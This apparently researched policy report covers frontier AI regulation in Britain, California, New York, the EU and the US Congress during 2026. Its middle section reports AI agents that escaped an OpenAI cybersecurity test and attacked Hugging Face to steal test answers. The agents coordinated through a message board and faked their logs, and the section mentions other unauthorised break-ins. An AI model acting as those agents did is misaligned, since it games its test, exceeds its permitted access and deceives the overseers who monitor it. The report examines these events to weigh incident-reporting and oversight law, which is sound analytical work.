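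In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would put the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute more independent of ministers. The government planned to consult on a bill but kept postponing the consultation. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems like ChatGPT. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill, which would also address copyright and take at least another year.

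That bill did not appear either. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) described it as scrapped, after Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had come close to confirming this. Official statements were vaguer. When an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". In July, ministers answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

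Ministers most often argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", as Narayan put it in February. They also worried about costs to business. *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026) contrasted Britain's "pragmatic approach" with unnecessary red tape and called the institute a "huge advantage". The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in September 2026 that frontier technology mainly came from the United States and China, which created "a difficult situation" (LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks*).

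The first reason doesn't really explain the delay, because Labour had promised to regulate only the few most powerful models. A government can regulate the vast majority of systems at the point of use and still set separate rules for a handful of developers. Regulating use also does little when a model causes harm during training or testing, before it has any customers. When asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan cited the existing rules on use and new powers to bring chatbots under the law on illegal content (Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026)). Neither would require a developer to test for loss of control.

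### How a test comes about

The institute makes voluntary agreements with the major developers that let it examine their models before release. It assesses the models' abilities, tries to defeat their safeguards and suggests improvements. In April 2026 Narayan said that it had tested over 30 models. According to Westminster Brief, a minister had told the Lords in February that it had conducted more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months", but this was probably a garbled version of the total since 2023.

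The same minister said the institute tested models against "clear red lines", including deception and the ability to copy themselves without help. Crossing one of these lines has no legal consequences. The institute can tell the company, warn ministers and perhaps publish its findings, but it cannot require a fix or delay the release.

In its 2024 account of its methods, the institute said it would release only some of its results, and would hold back commercially sensitive material and anything that might harm national security. It also said that it did not certify models as safe. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But Parliament can struggle to find out what the institute knows. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request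 for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during a recess, when the MPs were unavailable.

If a company refuses access, the main sanction is embarrassment. Months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release. A Commons committee responded in May 2024 by urging the next government to name developers that did not submit their models, according to Wired-Gov. Anyone can download and test an open model, so the institute did not need the developer's permission to study one like Kimi K3, but it could not download the model before the public could.

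The arrangement did give the institute an early look at OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyberattacks. De Zoete told MPs in a letter that the institute had tested the model before its public release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. California and New York have no right to such a test. But OpenAI did not need the institute's approval to release the model. De Zoete wrote that the institute could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", in a passage quoted by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He did not claim that it could test every new model.

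### Three weeks in September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. According to Mint, a senior American official called it "our policy with every new frontier model". The British had tested Astra, so either the Americans had finished testing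 it first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Access returned on 12 October, when Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

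### Calls for a statute

The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* proposes duties for everyone in the supply chain, prior approval for some high-risk systems and a single regulator able to impose penalties. The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the ability to challenge automated decisions, so its bill would resemble the EU's whole AI Act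 more than California's SB 53. But it also proposes prohibiting the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details left to public consultation (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). The government's reply was due by 14 November, and none seems to have appeared by the end of that month.

Ministers offered something smaller in October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said they would "explore" strengthening a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover loss of control, and look at how to report near misses. This wording did not commit the government to the amendments, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presented them as settled. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research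 body, said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that even the reporting duty might fall only on the hospitals and utilities that an AI agent attacked. A hospital reporting that its network went down may not know which model was responsible or what the developer knew about it.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including no right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee's proposed regulator could also pause dangerous training (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*), which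 goes further than any of the American state laws.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. The institute had written to him that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). In response, Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, under which developers would report incidents and independent experts would check how they manage risks. At home, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). California already requires incident reports, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

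### Would a law get better information?

A company that volunteers a model for testing has less reason to hide the model's faults than one that expects a fine. It can turn off the safeguards, explain odd results and let the testers change their plans when they find something. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's access. The comparison with Brussels seems to support him. In spring 2026 the European Commission had a law but had not been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the institute had not missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

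But the Commission could not enforce its model rules until August, and it had fewer specialists who could make a test useful to the company. The comparison supports hiring good testers more than it supports doing without a law. The events of September also showed that a company's goodwill may not be enough, because its home government can object.

A British statute would not have solved all of this. If Parliament had made testing by the institute a condition of offering a frontier model in Britain, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to American organisations. With Opus 5.5, it would have had to choose between delaying the British launch and defying the White House. The law would have given Britain some bargaining power, limited by how much the British market was worth to the company. It would have had more direct force over work done in Britain, such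 as Google DeepMind's research in London.

The Commons committee wants to preserve the institute's relationships by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator. That division is sensible, but it leaves open whether the institute must tell the regulator when it finds something dangerous. If it must, companies may become as guarded with it as they would be with an enforcer. If it keeps the finding confidential, the regulator will need its own testers and its own right to examine the model.

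## What the laws did when AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was the first serious test of the incident-reporting rules in California and the EU. California's law had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. OpenAI did report it to the EU, although it is debatable whether the EU's rules required this. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

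### The attack and the other breaches

The agents attacked Hugging Face essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, though it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

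Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed that its systems had also gained unauthorised access elsewhere. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. Independent researchers then reported that the agents had also targeted RubyGems, a software package registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

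Outside researchers could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, a period that did not include the May warnings. They agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

### Whether California was owed a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the attack if it fitted any of them.

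| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight is a listed danger, but the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury | No |
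| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their logs | Unclear |

The first and third rows follow from the absence of injuries. California did not require OpenAI to report an attack by 700 agents on a company that much of the AI industry relies on, but it would have required a report if the agents had disabled one hospital computer and injured one patient. Winshell had described this weakness in 2025, under the heading "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report".

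Deception can fall under SB 53 even if it injures no one, so the faked logs matter most. The law exempts deception during an evaluation that the developer designed to bring it out. On a narrow reading, this exemption covers the attack, because OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills and a company that asks a model to break into computers should expect some deception. Faking logs to cheat on a test is also weak evidence that a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

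On a broader reading, the exemption does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. The exemption makes sense when developers deliberately provoke deception, because otherwise they would have to report every successful test for deception. The agents also went well beyond cheating, and hundreds of them attacked an outside company together without human oversight. Such an attack is harder to stop if the developer cannot trust its logs.

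The broader reading of the exemption seems right, but whether a report was due would still depend on who or what relied on the faked logs. If OpenAI's staff or monitoring software relied on them, the agents subverted its monitoring, and a report was probably due. If only the test's scoring program read them, it is harder to argue that the agents subverted monitoring. This gives companies a perverse incentive to monitor their agents less, since the agents would then have less monitoring to subvert. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

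California officials took the narrower view of the law as a whole. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings later that month, so the office may not have had all the facts about the deception when it reached this view. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for incidents such as laptop thefts, but it is a poor reason to exclude an attack by the developer's own models.

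Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the legislature passed the law. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What New York's earlier text would have required

OpenAI owed New York no report, because the RAISE Act's duties start on 1 January 2027. Even if the Act had been in force, OpenAI probably would not have had to report, since New York adopted California's four kinds of reportable incident. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies only to those incidents.

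The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would probably have required a report, because its broader definition covered models acting on their own and failures of important safety controls, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not show the required increase in the risk of 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but that would have been hard to argue after hundreds of agents broke into another company. Less than four months before the attack, Hochul signed the amendment that removed this definition.

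Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill had a similar definition and a 72-hour deadline. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, because its ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and evaluation, so OpenAI could still have run the test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that the audits and precautions the bill required could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring, but only if the first audit had taken place before July.

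In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". After the attack, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator.

### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

Since August 2025, the EU had required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce that requirement until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack, so OpenAI faced no immediate fine if it did not report the attack.

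The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, so the answer under the Act depends on what the agents accessed or damaged. If they exposed personal data, OpenAI may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Lasting damage to Hugging Face's systems might count as serious harm to property.

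The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, fits the attack better. It expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and requires a first report within five days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A developer could also argue that a model still in testing falls under the Act's research exemption. That argument might matter more for a company that never sells the model in Europe.

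OpenAI did not test these arguments. On 31 July Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed an official report with the AI Office on the Hugging Face attack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems. Euractiv adds that OpenAI had not reported the German website either.

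*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) instead describes a formal report about the German website. Euractiv is more likely to be right, since it was in contact with the Commission and published ten days later. Hennis may have mistaken a statement about the Hugging Face report for one about the website. He also notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

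Under the Code, "near misses" can also require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, Hennis explains, although the signatory does not have to report them to the AI Office. The takeover of the German website could qualify as a near miss. California has no such category, so an event that falls just short of its definition triggers no specific duty.

The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company unsure whether to report has less reason to stay silent. The EU probably learned more than California because its definition was broader and it already had regular contact with the companies. But OpenAI decided for itself which of its incidents were serious, and the RubyGems activity came to light only through independent researchers.

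### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, accusing the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while testing them, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the July attack.

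The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Other alleged targets included foreign government databases with sensitive health information. NPR reports that 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. No court has yet tested the allegations, and a loss of control could mean anything from a brief escape to an attack on the scale of July's.

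The state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for violating SB 53. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53, but some of the allegations closely match its rules. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

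Larger fines do not seem to explain the choice. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. That is a fifth of the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A court might instead count, for example, the number of customers OpenAI misled, which could raise the total considerably.

Under the older laws, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The nuisance claim also does not depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the state's emergency office had said the attack did not meet it. Bonta could present the lawsuit as an ordinary case of dangerous conduct. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he told reporters, the rule was that nobody should build or test things that could hurt people without proper safeguards.

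Difficulty getting evidence may have been another reason. To show that OpenAI broke its safety framework, the state must know what OpenAI's staff did and when. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53 gives the state no inspectors who could have collected better records earlier.

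OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that every major AI company had found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they are not evidence against the charges that OpenAI misled the public or withheld information from the state.

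### Rules written after the attack

OpenAI itself was among the first to ask for changes. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The monitoring requirement addressed one of OpenAI's own failures, since it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that such safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and reports an expert's suspicion that OpenAI could benefit if smaller competitors had to bear the same costs. Both motives are plausible, and the proposed rule would be useful either way.

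Newsom signed two bills on outside audits on 9 September. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Bauer-Kahan said that industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws seem not to require frontier developers to hire auditors, since Newsom was asking his officials nine days later how to make independent checks compulsory.

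That request was part of an order on 18 September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom wanted recommendations by 16 November on placing outside evaluators in AI companies, independently checking safety frameworks, creating a "kill switch", and expanding incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He had vetoed compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024.

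Newsom gave the reason in a Politico interview, reprinted in California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026): "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this."

The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. It proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53, by contrast, lets each developer choose its own. Several of the other proposals would have mattered in July, though not all:

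| Proposal | Under SB 53 | Likely effect in July |
|---|---|---|
| Report more kinds of incident, the critical ones within 48 hours | Four narrow kinds, within 15 days | California would probably have received a report |
| Independent testing during training, development and use | No compulsory testing by outsiders | Testers might have found the weak test environment |
| Protect contractors and former employees who raise concerns | Only current staff who work on such risks | Someone might have reported the warnings from May |
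| Let the state order an emergency shutdown | No such power | Little, since OpenAI learned of the attack too late |
| Let the state limit the use of AI to design AI | No such power | None |

The wider definition of an incident would have mattered more than the 48-hour deadline, because the state thought no report was due under the current definition. A shutdown power is useless if nobody knows that agents have escaped, so it would depend on the kind of monitoring OpenAI had asked California to require.

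Under the proposal, the state could order a shutdown only if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. The order would stay in force while the developer challenged it in court, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Developers would also have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers and let independent experts test the plans regularly. According to the report, however, it is hard to shut down a model already running on somebody else's servers.

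The state would license the independent auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lacked expertise or independence. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies. This would deal with a weakness of Illinois's audit law, under which the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies, according to CalMatters.

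The proposed limits on AI that designs AI go well beyond what happened at Hugging Face. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap that research if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The report does not recommend an immediate cap. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, argues that a cap may come too late if the state waits until the danger is clear. Of the proposals, this one most clearly tries to act before a disaster, because nobody has yet seen an AI system design its successors without human involvement and cause one.

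Most of the other proposals respond to incidents. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's model duties all passed before AI agents were known to have attacked outside companies on this scale. Illinois's governor signed his state's law on 6 July, days before the Hugging Face attack. By November California had a particular failure to fix, as Congress had in 1938, and Newsom wanted powers he had rejected when the danger was still hypothetical. Unlike in 1938, nobody had died, so the proposals, if adopted, would still be in place before the kind of mass-casualty disaster that SB 53 defines.

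Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2025, before the attack, so it could not have prompted the bills, though it may have helped them become law.

### The wait for a new legislature

Newsom wanted legislators to turn the report into law within 30 days, before he left office. In late November, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had already drafted legislation. Newsom warned that leaving the legislation to his successor would delay it by "five, six months", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

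The legislative calendar made his plan unlikely to succeed. California's two-year session ended on 30 November, and all pending bills expired. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December, mainly to organise itself, and then adjourn until 4 January, the day governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. The legislative expert Chris Micheli thought a special session in December unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). As of early December, legislators had passed none of the November proposals.

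Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, though he did not name them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Newsom also planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before any of the bills passed.

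Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent checks, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He could call a special session himself, which CalMatters says would let new laws take effect immediately. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost a year and a half after the attack.

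## The federal government: attempts to override the state laws, and no statute of its own

California's frontier rules, including any that Becerra signs in 2027, will last only if Congress does not override them. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can write the override into the statute, or courts can infer it when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and a federal agency can override one only with powers Congress has given it.

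A federal statute can set a ceiling, which bars states from imposing stricter requirements, or a floor, which allows stricter ones. By early December 2026, Congress had set neither for frontier AI, so the laws of California, New York and Illinois were still intact.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

The first attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, would have had the most legal force. The House of Representatives passed it in spring 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of receiving certain broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had been signed by then, and the House's text would have barred the states from enforcing them until 2035.

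President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money from a federal broadband programme for purposes other than building networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. A state can keep its AI law by giving up that money, and the task force can stop a law only by persuading a court.

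Without a federal AI statute, the task force would have to rely on other arguments, such as that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. That argument looks weak against the frontier laws, because in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

Neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. The department and xAI did both challenge Colorado's AI Act in court. That law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before a judge ruled. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* nonetheless reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court over a state AI law. In August the department backed xAI against a Minnesota law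 on fake nude images, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*.

The Justice Department may since have made challenging state laws less of a priority. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that an October memo folded the department's earlier AI task force into a new one. The new task force's listed duties concern prosecuting unlawful uses of AI and do not include challenging state laws.

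In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework did not change anyone's legal duties.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, an agency mainly explains how it reads existing law, and courts do not have to agree. The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws poorly, because it is aimed at states that push companies to change a model's answers, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports.

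### The Great American AI Act

That left preemption to Congress. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attempted one on 4 June 2026 with a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", meaning that similar duties would apply under federal law and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors.

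Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the draft's supporters included two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The White House posed a different problem because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

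The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts at 10^26 operations of training compute. It then sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development, both counted over the previous three years. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

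| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual independent audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
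| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed outside body that judges whether its precautions are adequate |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. California has no agency with that job. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the department could not extend the law to a small model that proved dangerous.

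The bill also drops the injury requirements that limit incident reporting under state laws. Developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of its agents.

The licensed bodies, called independent verification organizations, would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and report at least every six months. Illinois's auditors have a narrower task, mainly checking whether a company follows its own framework.

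That test could be lenient. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year but has a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of causing 10,000 deaths. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, or $130 million at about $13 million per life, which is close to the value US agencies use when weighing safety rules. The model would pass easily, though many people would still want stronger safeguards on it. The bill also does not itself require developers to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though the department's regulations could.

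Its strongest power is an emergency order, with which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean prison. No state frontier law in force gives officials a comparable power. The maximum penalty for breaching the other duties is $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million.

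### The clause on state laws

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. "New" could mean duties that states create after the federal act, or any duties beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the broader meaning, because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

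The July text omits the June draft's three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it. Some critics have missed this change. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was still criticising a three-year provision at a panel on 1 December.

States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on such laws, could probably continue, although the state might no longer be able to use a breach of SB 53 to support it. The whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

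Oddly, the clause does not mention bans on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, so a state that could no longer require a safety report might still be able to forbid a release. Companies would surely argue that the federal emergency power preempts such a ban, and a court might agree.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal act a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. The act would override state laws only where they protected people less. For example, the federal 72-hour reporting deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but the 48-hour deadline in Newsom's November report would remain. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require more frequent audits but give the auditors less access, and somebody would have to decide whether that was more protective.

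### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance her rewrite without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

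The original bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. Neither house had passed the bill by early December. If neither does before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

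The Democrats will still need Republican help, because they are four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster and lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump. There are also rival proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. State senator Scott Wiener, who has won a seat in the House, wants independently verified federal safety standards.

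The speakers at the 1 December panel included an industry lobbyist, a privacy advocate and Fiefia. None of them expected a comprehensive law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

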